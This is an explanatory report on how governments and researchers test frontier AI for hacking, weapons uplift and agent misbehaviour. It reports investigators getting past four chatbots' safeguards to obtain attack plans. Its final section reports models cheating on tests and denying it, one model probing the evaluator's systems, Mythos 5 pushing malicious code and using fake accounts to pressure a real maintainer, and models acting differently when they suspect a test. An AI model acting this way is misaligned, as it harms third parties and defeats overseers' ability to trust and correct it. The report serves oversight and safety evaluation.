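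Only six tasks in the suite would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take twelve. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth every time once the testers lifted the limit of 2.5 million tokens. Both models were well above the earlier trend, but the suite had no tasks long enough to measure how far. AISI said it could not tell whether the two results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Any doubling time quoted for models after Mythos Preview is an extrapolation.

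### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 and limited access to it. Soon afterwards, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

The result on The Last Ones, a simulated company network with a 32-step attack route, mattered more. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the route, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower, a second range that simulates a site with industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the test showed little about how it would handle the industrial ones.

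Anthropic then supplied a later version of the model, which did better on both ranges. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's partners also received this version. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the first version on The Last Ones. The table lists the main results for these models and later OpenAI models.

| Model | Range | Full solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
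| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | Cooling Tower | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 60%, so the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones could be luck. Luck is a much less likely explanation for the change from no model fully solving The Last Ones to models from two companies solving it several times.

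These networks were easy targets, with the same gaps that limited what the later Kimi K3 result could show, such as having no active defenders. AISI drew the same limited conclusion about small, weakly defended company systems and said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended ones.

Based on GPT-5.5, the institute sees hacking ability increasingly as a by-product of general progress in programming and in working without supervision, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, developers with no interest in hacking will still produce models that are good at it, and testers need to check every strong general model.

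### The flaws that Mythos found in real software

Anthropic's main evidence for restricting Mythos Preview was the vulnerabilities the model had found in real software. In April 2026 the company said that the model had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old. Anthropic withheld the details of most of the flaws because the software's maintainers had not yet fixed them, and it set up a programme worth more than $100 million to help them do so.

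Outsiders could check parts of this account. Maintainers confirm that a flaw is real when they accept a report and issue a fix, as OpenBSD's developers did. The total number of flaws is harder to verify. Anthropic said contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them, but Anthropic was paying those reviewers, and 198 is a small share of the thousands reported. UK AISI's published tests support the claim that Mythos Preview can find and exploit flaws by itself, but the institute used its own tasks and did not audit Anthropic's list.

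Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a research organisation's review of the public evidence, describes sceptics who thought Anthropic was exaggerating the model's hacking abilities. Some noted that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. The British results support this and weaken any suggestion that Mythos was unique. They don't show that Anthropic overstated the model's abilities, since the obvious reading is that two companies reached the same level within weeks of each other. Epoch AI also found that Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, was only modestly better than Mythos Preview on hacking benchmarks.

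In late July, UK AISI ran seven models through 122 attempts on two cyber ranges. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, investigators found unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs, and Mythos 5 had targeted real software developers.

### Zero Energy: a better-protected network

Through the summer, the range results were open to the objection that the networks had been built to be broken into. UK AISI therefore built Zero Energy, a simulation of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Its designers did not deliberately include a route to the attacker's goal. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The network has separate zones for office work, management and research. It runs endpoint protection, software that watches each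 machine for malicious activity, and it signs or encrypts its internal traffic.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reported that both OpenAI models reached the goal in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra, which lost a twelfth run to an unrelated technical fault, in 11 of 11 (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). At 95% confidence, 12 successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of roughly 74% or more. Chance can't account for the gap between these models and GPT-5.6 Sol.

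The testers told the models to gain administrative control of the research zone but not how to do it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, less than a professional tester would charge for a day's work. GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429.

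The caveats are substantial, and the institute published them itself:

- It had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. A criminal using the public product would have to get past them first.
- A setup error placed the models further inside the network than the testers had intended, though still without login details. The test therefore shows little about breaking in from outside.
- No security team was watching, and neither people nor AI responded to alarms.
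- The testers had switched off one set of Windows protections because it did not work well with the simulation, and the software had no fixes from September 2026 or later.
- The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own premises. Most real organisations use cloud services for logins and security.

The missing security team is probably the most important of these. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the AI security company Irregular, supports this. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on network attack tasks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 85%. On avoiding detection, it scored 52%, compared with 51%. Irregular judged that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Zero Energy did run automated protection, so the models faced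 some defenses. But an alert security team would have a lot of time to notice an attack that lasts 15 hours, and the published tests don't show how often one would.

OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if the model can build working zero-day exploits against many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. It rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High", and said it could not rule out "Critical" for the upcoming Astra because of strong results in preliminary tests. Zero Energy fits part of the "Critical" definition because it was a hardened target and the models had only a goal, but it was a simulation without defenders.

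None of these tests measures uplift, meaning how much a model helps a human attacker. UK AISI tested what the Astra models do alone. A skilled person might supply the judgement that the models lack, so the results are better read as a floor on what a person and a model could achieve together.

### Attacks on real organisations

The best-documented early case comes from a company, Anthropic, which reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used the company's Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decision points. False reports of success in the model's output slowed the attackers down. Anthropic named no victims and published little that would let outsiders confirm the account, although it was well placed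 to observe what its own product had done.

A year later, broader evidence came from the UK government. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports an NCSC statement of November 24 that attacks using AI had risen markedly since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents in which attackers used AI agents built for authorised security testing. Attackers reportedly used Artex, the tool attracting the most attention, in an intrusion at the European Commission. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the research firm Infrawatch found tools of this type running on 8,105 machines. These tools also have legitimate users, so the figure is not a count of attackers.

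The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses in these attacks were new, and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities. Attackers were combining the tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. AI changed the speed, scale, persistence and cost of the attacks. On this evidence, AI has made ordinary attacks easier to carry out in bulk, but the evidence doesn't show criminals doing what the Astra models did in Zero Energy.

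The NCSC's incident figures do not yet show a surge. In the year to August 31, 2026, it received 1,831 reports of attacks, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. Of these, 337 needed its support, down from 429 the previous year, and 80 were nationally significant, down from 204. Serious incidents therefore fell during the year in which models improved fastest. The comparison is imperfect because the counts depend on what victims choose to report and how the agency grades it, and because the year ended just before the rise that the NCSC described in November. The annual figures for 2027 will be a better test.

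### What the security agencies expect

*Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in May 2025, drew on classified intelligence as well as industry and academic sources. It judged that AI would almost certainly (a probability of 95% or more on the British intelligence scale) make parts of an intrusion more effective. It judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely (about 25% to 35%) up to 2027, and expected that skilled people would have to stay involved. It also expected that only highly capable states would get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations in the near term, and warned that "technical surprise is likely".

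By November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was predicting AI-powered attacks on critical national infrastructure within two years. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, said China was best placed to carry them out, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. The agency also rated it highly likely that ransomware using AI-powered malicious software would hit critical infrastructure by 2028. Horne denied that AI had created new ways to attack. The agency's announcement, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving old weaknesses open to discovery. Its annual review chapter, NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient.

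Zero Energy prompted stronger language from the NCSC. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the agency's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, told organisations to review any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier. He did not think the test proved that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he warned that the newest models, working alone, could break into the networks of some British companies with the security practices the agency commonly sees, and called this "perhaps likely". This does not strictly contradict the May 2025 forecast, which concerned advanced attacks, because many company networks can be breached without one. But it means the NCSC no longer assumes that an intrusion requires a skilled human operator.

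How soon criminals get such models depends largely on open-weight releases. UK AISI found in July 2026 that recent open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Haigh used a range of 4 to 6 months and concluded that open models would probably match Astra during 2027. Results on The Last Ones fit that range. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, averaged 17 steps, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. The forecast assumes that developers will keep publishing their strongest models and that the gap will not widen at the frontier, and neither is certain.

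In June 2026, when Washington restricted some American models, the Five Eyes intelligence partners (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) made a bolder forecast. They said in a joint statement that frontier models would transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". CyberScoop noted that the statement cited no classified sources for this conclusion, and reported that the agencies expected advanced hacking abilities to be widely available within the year. The version published by the NSA urges company leaders to act now, because assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date in months. Zero Energy bore out the forecast of rapid change. The forecast of wide availability is harder to judge in early December, because Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models in July and the strongest American models still have safeguards.

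### The cryptography results of November 2026

Governments' tests so far had measured what a model could do, but on November 30, 2026, they had to assess something a model had discovered. Anthropic published four papers of results that an internal Claude model had found about lattice cryptography, a family of methods for protecting data against future quantum computers. A lattice is a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions, and the methods are secure only if certain puzzles about the grid, such as finding the point nearest to a given position, are too hard to solve. Designers often use grids with extra mathematical structure to keep the keys small, but an attacker may be able to use that structure too.

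According to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), one of four papers describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice system. Computers have checked the proofs, so the mathematics is not in dispute. The attack is an algorithm for a quantum computer that solves certain structured problems in quasi-polynomial time. The number of steps it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, but much more slowly than the exponential growth on which designers rely. For a problem of size 1,024, for example, an exponential attack might take 2 to the power of 1,024 steps and a quasi-polynomial one 2 to the power of 100, which is vastly smaller but still out of practical reach. The actual number of steps depends on details that these round numbers leave out.

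The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, promptly examined whether the theoretical advance threatened particular systems. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the American standards for key exchange and digital signatures. The panel expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to continue moving to quantum-resistant cryptography. On December 3 NIST, which issues both standards, said that it had assessed the results and remained confident in the standards.

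Outsiders can follow every step of this work by reading the papers, rerunning the checks on the proofs and comparing the panel's reasoning with NIST's conclusion. They cannot do this for a second set of discoveries, which is unpublished. The NCSC said that these findings concern cryptography in use today and are separate from Anthropic's lattice work, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The findings led American officials to issue the joint statement of December 2, which urged a faster move to quantum-resistant methods but denied any "immediate and widespread threat".

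There is good reason for the secrecy, since publishing a weakness in systems that people still depend on would help attackers before the owners could replace them. Oddly, though, officials asked for faster change because of a finding that outsiders cannot check, while the finding that anyone can check led NIST to leave its standards alone. The advice is still fairly safe, because the panel that examined the public result recommended the same move for its own reasons, and data that an attacker copies today may become readable once someone builds a large enough quantum computer. It is much harder for outsiders to judge how urgent the move is, since that depends on a weakness they have not seen.

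## What evidence do they have that AI helps people build weapons or plan attacks?

UK AISI can give a model a simulated company network and watch how far it gets, but it can't run the same kind of test on a biological weapon because making one is illegal and dangerous. Evaluators therefore test parts of the problem, such as a model's knowledge of laboratory methods, and have to infer the overall risk from the results. The public evidence consists mainly of British test scores, one large experiment that a private research group ran in a real laboratory, and attack plans that US government auditors obtained from four chatbots in spring 2026.

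### Knowing the answer and helping a beginner

Outscoring virologists on virology questions shows that a model contains a lot of virology knowledge. Saying that a beginner could use the model to do something they otherwise couldn't is a much bigger claim. The beginner has to know what to ask, notice wrong answers, get the right materials and do the work by hand. Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to put into words, such as how to tell by eye whether cells in a dish are healthy.

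Only an uplift study, which compares people who have a model with people who don't, can show whether the model helps. Most official tests compare models with experts instead. These tests are cheaper and give a reasonable early warning, because a model that lacks the relevant knowledge can't help anyone.

### The British scores

AISI's *Trends Report* mixes both kinds of comparison. The table sets out what the institute measured in chemistry and biology, and against whom.

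| What AISI measured | Comparison | Best result by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended biology questions | Experts with doctorates, who scored 38% | About 60% above the experts' score |
| Troubleshooting questions about laboratory work | Experts, who scored 44% in biology and 38% in chemistry | Almost 90% above the experts' score |
| Troubleshooting from photographs | Experts, who scored 42%, 48% and 64% on three tasks | Above the experts for the first time in mid-2025 |
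| Protocols that models wrote | A ten-point scale, on which anything below five is unworkable | Workable protocols from late 2024 |
| Protocols that non-experts wrote for recovering a virus | Non-experts with only the internet | 4.7 times the odds of a workable protocol |

The percentages in the last column are relative, so a score 60% above the experts' 38% is about 61%. The best model still missed about 39% of the biology questions. The questions are hard enough that an expert working outside a narrow specialty would also miss many of them.

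Only the last row compares beginners who had AI with beginners who didn't, and the effect is large. The confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 7.9, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If one in five people with only the internet had written a workable protocol, 4.7 times the odds would mean that slightly more than half of those with AI did so, not 4.7 times as many.

But the beginners in this study produced a document. Other AI models graded the protocols that models wrote, and AISI checked some of those protocols in a laboratory. AISI also reported that in its internal studies, beginners with a chatbot could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. These studies are closer to what governments want to know, but AISI gave no success rate for people without a chatbot. Heavy users may also have been more determined participants who would have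 done better anyway.

### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Most of them work at Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. They randomly gave 77 participants access to chatbots and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet with AI tools blocked.

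The participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks modelled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus that researchers use in gene therapy. Participants had a stocked laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions beyond safety training, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The chatbots, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

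The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was whether a person completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with chatbots did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). If chatbots made no difference, luck would produce a result at least this favourable to them about three times in four (P = 0.76).

The secondary results look better for the chatbots, whose users succeeded more often on four of the five tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of chatbot users succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other participants (P = 0.059), just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was 79.7% to 62.5% (P = 0.025). Chatbot users also got their cells growing about six days sooner, and more of them reached each step for 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

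Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which they had not originally planned to do. They estimated that a chatbot makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This implies a roughly 86% probability that chatbots help at all, and any help is probably modest.

### How much the trial can rule out

The trial was too small to reliably detect a difference because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned it assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the chatbot group would finish the central tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters had guessed 12% and 27%. Completion rates were near 6%, which left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The finding of "no significant difference" is therefore compatible with a doubling, which would matter a great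 deal to a security agency.

The results are harder to reconcile with a very large effect. If chatbots had multiplied the odds of finishing by 4.7, as they did for protocol writing in the British study, about a quarter of the people who had them would have finished, whereas about one in twenty did. Chatbots in 2025 seem to have helped far more with writing a workable plan than with carrying it out.

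The participants' chat logs suggest why. The chatbots could give good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. People with chatbots made their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but their requests were right about as often. AISI found a similar weakness in its own tests, where models could find the pieces of a DNA design but struggled to put them together. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, which fits the idea that some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Unlike AISI, Hong and colleagues found no link between heavier chatbot use and success, although they could check this only for growing cells.

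The trial's biggest limitation now is its age. Most participants used Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 or related models, and GPT-5 became available only two weeks before the trial ended. Models have since become much better at long technical tasks, and people have had another year to learn how to use chatbots. Newer models with specialist tools could fix errors in DNA design, and Hong and colleagues mention a biology system that already makes far fewer of them. Better models would help less with unsteady hands or a contaminated dish, at least until they can watch the work and correct it. The researchers caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

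The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways. An attacker would have to obtain materials and a laboratory, then join the steps into one working process. The participants were given the materials and laboratory, never had to join the steps, and did some tasks that the researchers had simplified. The trial is good evidence that chatbots of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks, but it is poor evidence about late 2026. Repeating it with current models would probably add more to the public record than further question sets would.

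### Attack plans from four chatbots

Planning a bombing takes less skill than making a virus, and members of Congress were asking about AI's role in it well before any government test. In March 2026 Representative August Pfluger requested a review of how AI had changed terrorism. His letter, quoted in Nextgov's *Lawmaker calls for GAO review of threat actors weaponizing AI* (2026), described the challenges as "not well understood". In April, according to a news report on the House Homeland Security Committee's website, lawmakers watched a demonstration of how people could use AI tools to get help with attacks. Such a demonstration can show that this is possible, but it doesn't measure how often it would work.

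The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, went further in a separate investigation for Senator Maggie Hassan. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) is dated October 16 and was released on November 18. Investigators posed as ordinary users of the four most-used chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, without telling the companies. With experts' help, they chose two scenarios, a bombing intended to kill many people and sabotage of the power grid to damage the economy, and randomly assigned two chatbots to each.

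Every chatbot's safeguards responded at some point, for example with a refusal, but the investigators got past them all with well-known techniques, and each chatbot produced a plan in under 12 hours. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, so these were consumer products and, in some cases, not the companies' strongest models at the time.

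GAO judged the plans viable based on its own research, site surveillance and interviews with experts. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's technology and cybersecurity audits, said in an interview for Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* that a bomb squad commander had confirmed that the explosive device would work. Other experts thought the grid attacks would have an effect, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). These are expert opinions on plans that nobody carried out, which is about as far as a safe test can go. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that investigators did not test every instruction and that some plans contained mistakes, including inaccurate maps and the wrong date for an event. GAO assessed whether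 the information could help with planning and did not claim that an attack would have succeeded.

GAO's test had no comparison group working without AI. GAO said the information "wasn't new" and that the chatbots' contribution was to assemble it within hours, "rather than weeks or months". Speed is a plausible advantage, since a faster plotter gives the police less time to notice. But GAO did not time anyone doing the same work with a search engine, so it had no measurement to support the claim about weeks and months. When Anthropic objected that the test had no baseline and so could not measure uplift, GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but replied that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. That is a fair description of what it had been asked to do.

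It is also unclear how much of each plan came from the chatbot. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI asked GAO to separate these contributions, and GAO responded by referring to its description of its methods. GAO agreed with Anthropic that four trials are too few for statistical significance. The results also can't be used to rank the chatbots, because they were tested on different scenarios.

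The companies mostly replied that their products had improved. OpenAI said that when it reran the requests behind 325 responses on GPT-6 Astra, the model refused more often and gave safer answers. Nobody outside the company has repeated that check. Google noted that GAO had tested earlier models. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, argued that the paid American accounts GAO used carry less risk than free or foreign ones. Anthropic asked for enough detail to reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*.

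GAO made no recommendations because it normally directs them at federal agencies, and this time it had examined private products. For the same reason, its appendices contain letters from the four companies and none from an agency. The official response has come from Congress. Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January 2027, has promised an early hearing and is considering mandatory safety testing.

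GAO did clearly establish that determined amateurs could use familiar tricks to get past the safeguards of all four leading chatbots. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which eight of ten chatbots helped would-be attackers in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped in every response, while Claude discouraged the user in 76% of responses. These rates measure how willing a chatbot is to answer, but the answers may still be of no use to an attacker.

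Police have also begun to find evidence of attackers using widely available chatbots. In January 2025 a man set off an explosion in a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel, and police said he had consulted ChatGPT while preparing. Florida's attorney general is investigating OpenAI after a shooting at Florida State University, whose suspected gunman allegedly discussed plans with ChatGPT beforehand. These two cases don't show whether the attackers would have managed without ChatGPT or how common such use is.

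### Developers' own thresholds

Developers have to decide how to release a model before this kind of evidence is conclusive. Many use thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger protections. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns non-novel weapons, which people already know how to make, and the higher one concerns novel weapons.

In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document released with the model in September 2026, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The two decisions rest on different evidence. The lower threshold concerns known weapons, where the main fear is that a model will give less skilled people abilities that only specialists had, and the Hong trial is directly relevant to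 that. The higher threshold concerns novel weapons, which have no recipe to look up, and the people who could make the most use of a model are already experts. Because experts can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions, the trial is weak evidence about them, and the British scores on expert-level questions matter more.

A decision to treat a model as having reached a threshold is often a precaution. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protections with Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. Opus 4 was one of the models in the Hong trial. The trial's weak result doesn't prove the precaution wrong, partly because the trial could not rule out a moderate effect and its results appeared nine months after the model. If companies waited for laboratory trials, they would always be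 choosing protections for models already on sale.

Governments rely on these thresholds more than their own documents suggest. AISI tests models against the developers' thresholds as well as on its own tasks. In the United States, the covered frontier model label depends only on hacking ability, so there is no public federal threshold for biology. In practice the developer decides how much help is too much, and usually also judges whether its model gives that much. This makes some sense, because the company knows its model best and has to build the protections. But a company loses money when it restricts a product, and two companies may draw the line in different places. A government tester who checks a model against the company's threshold has accepted the company's view of what counts as dangerous. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's judgement on Mythos 5.2, but in *Fable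 and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) he doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

### Evidence that governments can't publish

Better public evidence would help with many of these disputes, but a good test of dangerous knowledge usually contains some of that knowledge. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks. GAO left out its prompts, its methods for getting past the safeguards and which chatbots produced each plan, and it held what Walsh called a "rigorous internal debate" about whether to publish at all. Hong and colleagues used a harmless virus, but an advisory board that included national security experts still weighed the risks before approving publication. Withholding details also makes weaknesses harder to fix. Anthropic, for instance, can't easily repair a weakness in Claude if GAO won't tell it what the weakness was.

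The law makes it hard to test whether AI helps people build nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about their design from the moment it exists, whoever produced it, unless officials declassify it. Anyone checking whether a model's answers are correct therefore needs a security clearance, and the reference answers are also secret. That is why CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified facilities and the TRAINS taskforce includes the Energy Department's laboratories.

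Little of this work is public. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that maintains the American nuclear stockpile, had built a classifier to separate worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic reported 96% accuracy in preliminary testing. Government specialists had also been testing Claude for nuclear knowledge since 2024, but their findings are not public.

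## Do governments assess the risk that AI agents act against instructions?

An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf. It can run programs, browse the web and use any accounts it has access to. If a user asks about medical spending, a chatbot writes a paragraph, while an agent may open twenty websites, write a program to collect the figures, and look for another route when a site blocks it.

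Tests for hacking and weapons assume that a person wants to do harm and asks a model for help. An agent can also cause harm that nobody intended. For example, it may break into a computer to complete an innocent request, even if the developer has forbidden break-ins. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), an introduction to overseeing agents, lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies among the things that overseers need to catch.

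Testers need to know both what a model can do and how often it does something forbidden when nobody is pushing it to. The second question is harder to answer, because the result is useful only if the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. UK AISI publishes work on both questions, while the American government has published far less.

### The abilities an agent would need

AISI's autonomy tests include software tasks that would take a human expert at least an hour. The best models finished fewer than 5% of these tasks in late 2023 and more than 40% by mid-2025. The ability to complete long tasks matters because an agent that loses track of its task after ten minutes can't do much damage alone.

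The *Trends Report* also covers self-replication, in which a model copies itself onto other computers without being asked to. A developer may be unable to switch off a copy running outside its own servers. AISI's RepliBench tests cover four steps: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing the copy, and keeping it running. The tasks include passing financial services' identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on the 11 tests that AISI tracked. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

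AISI thought these models were unlikely to replicate in the real world. The tests are simplified. The models did best at the early steps, such as getting money and computing power, and struggled with the later ones. A real attempt would also need every step to work in sequence without anyone noticing. If each of four steps independently worked 60% of the time, all four would work about 13% of the time. The odds would be higher if the agent could retry failed steps and lower if failures set off alarms. AISI's figures predate Claude Mythos Preview and the Astra models, which are much better at long tasks.

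AISI also looked for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. A model that did this could hide its other dangerous abilities. Models can sandbag when testers tell them to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated checks. To see whether they do it unprompted, AISI ran an automated search over more than 2,700 records of its past tests and found no case of a model writing that it meant to underperform. The search would have missed any model that didn't state its intention. In a few cases, models noticed they were being tested and acted differently.

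### Misbehaviour inside AISI's own tests

By the summer of 2026, the ministers' December 2025 reassurance that no model had behaved harmfully in these tests was out of date. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that UK AISI caught five models cheating on hacking tasks in July, and that most of them didn't acknowledge it when asked. AISI treats its counts as minimums because its detection software may have missed some cheating. In one case, the testers had misconfigured a task so that no one could solve it, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

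Cheating on an exercise is far less serious than loss of control, but it follows the same pattern, in which an agent with a goal meets an obstacle and goes outside the permitted route. The same month, Claude Mythos 5 followed this pattern when it targeted real software developers outside the test. According to AISI (2026), in the worst case Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. This is a supply-chain attack, which targets software that other people's systems depend on. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

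Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about 21%. If these are among the ten that AISI counted across all seven models, the other six models had only one in 79 attempts, so the problem was mostly specific to Mythos 5. The conditions were also looser than a customer's would be, because AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and deliberately given it internet access, which was its normal practice at the time but no longer is. Even so, the incident happened while people whose job is to anticipate such incidents were supervising, and most companies that use agents have less expertise.

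### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. The Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) notes that in one pre-release test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

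Test results are weaker evidence when a model suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2 of 100 test runs and suspects a test in 96 of the 100. If suspicion makes no difference, its true rate is about 2%. But if it never breaks the rule when it suspects a test, both violations came from the other four runs, and its rate when it suspects nothing is 50%. The overall score is 2% in both cases. Testers could compare the four runs without suspicion with the rest, but four runs are too few to show much. They could also try to build more convincing tests, but this gets harder as models get better at recognizing tests.

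The 96% figure may overstate the problem, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought. Anthropic uses a narrower measure, examining a model's internal activity for signs that awareness of a test affected a real choice. It found such signs in 43% of its audit records for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) objects that the company doesn't say whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, which is the information a government assessor would need most.

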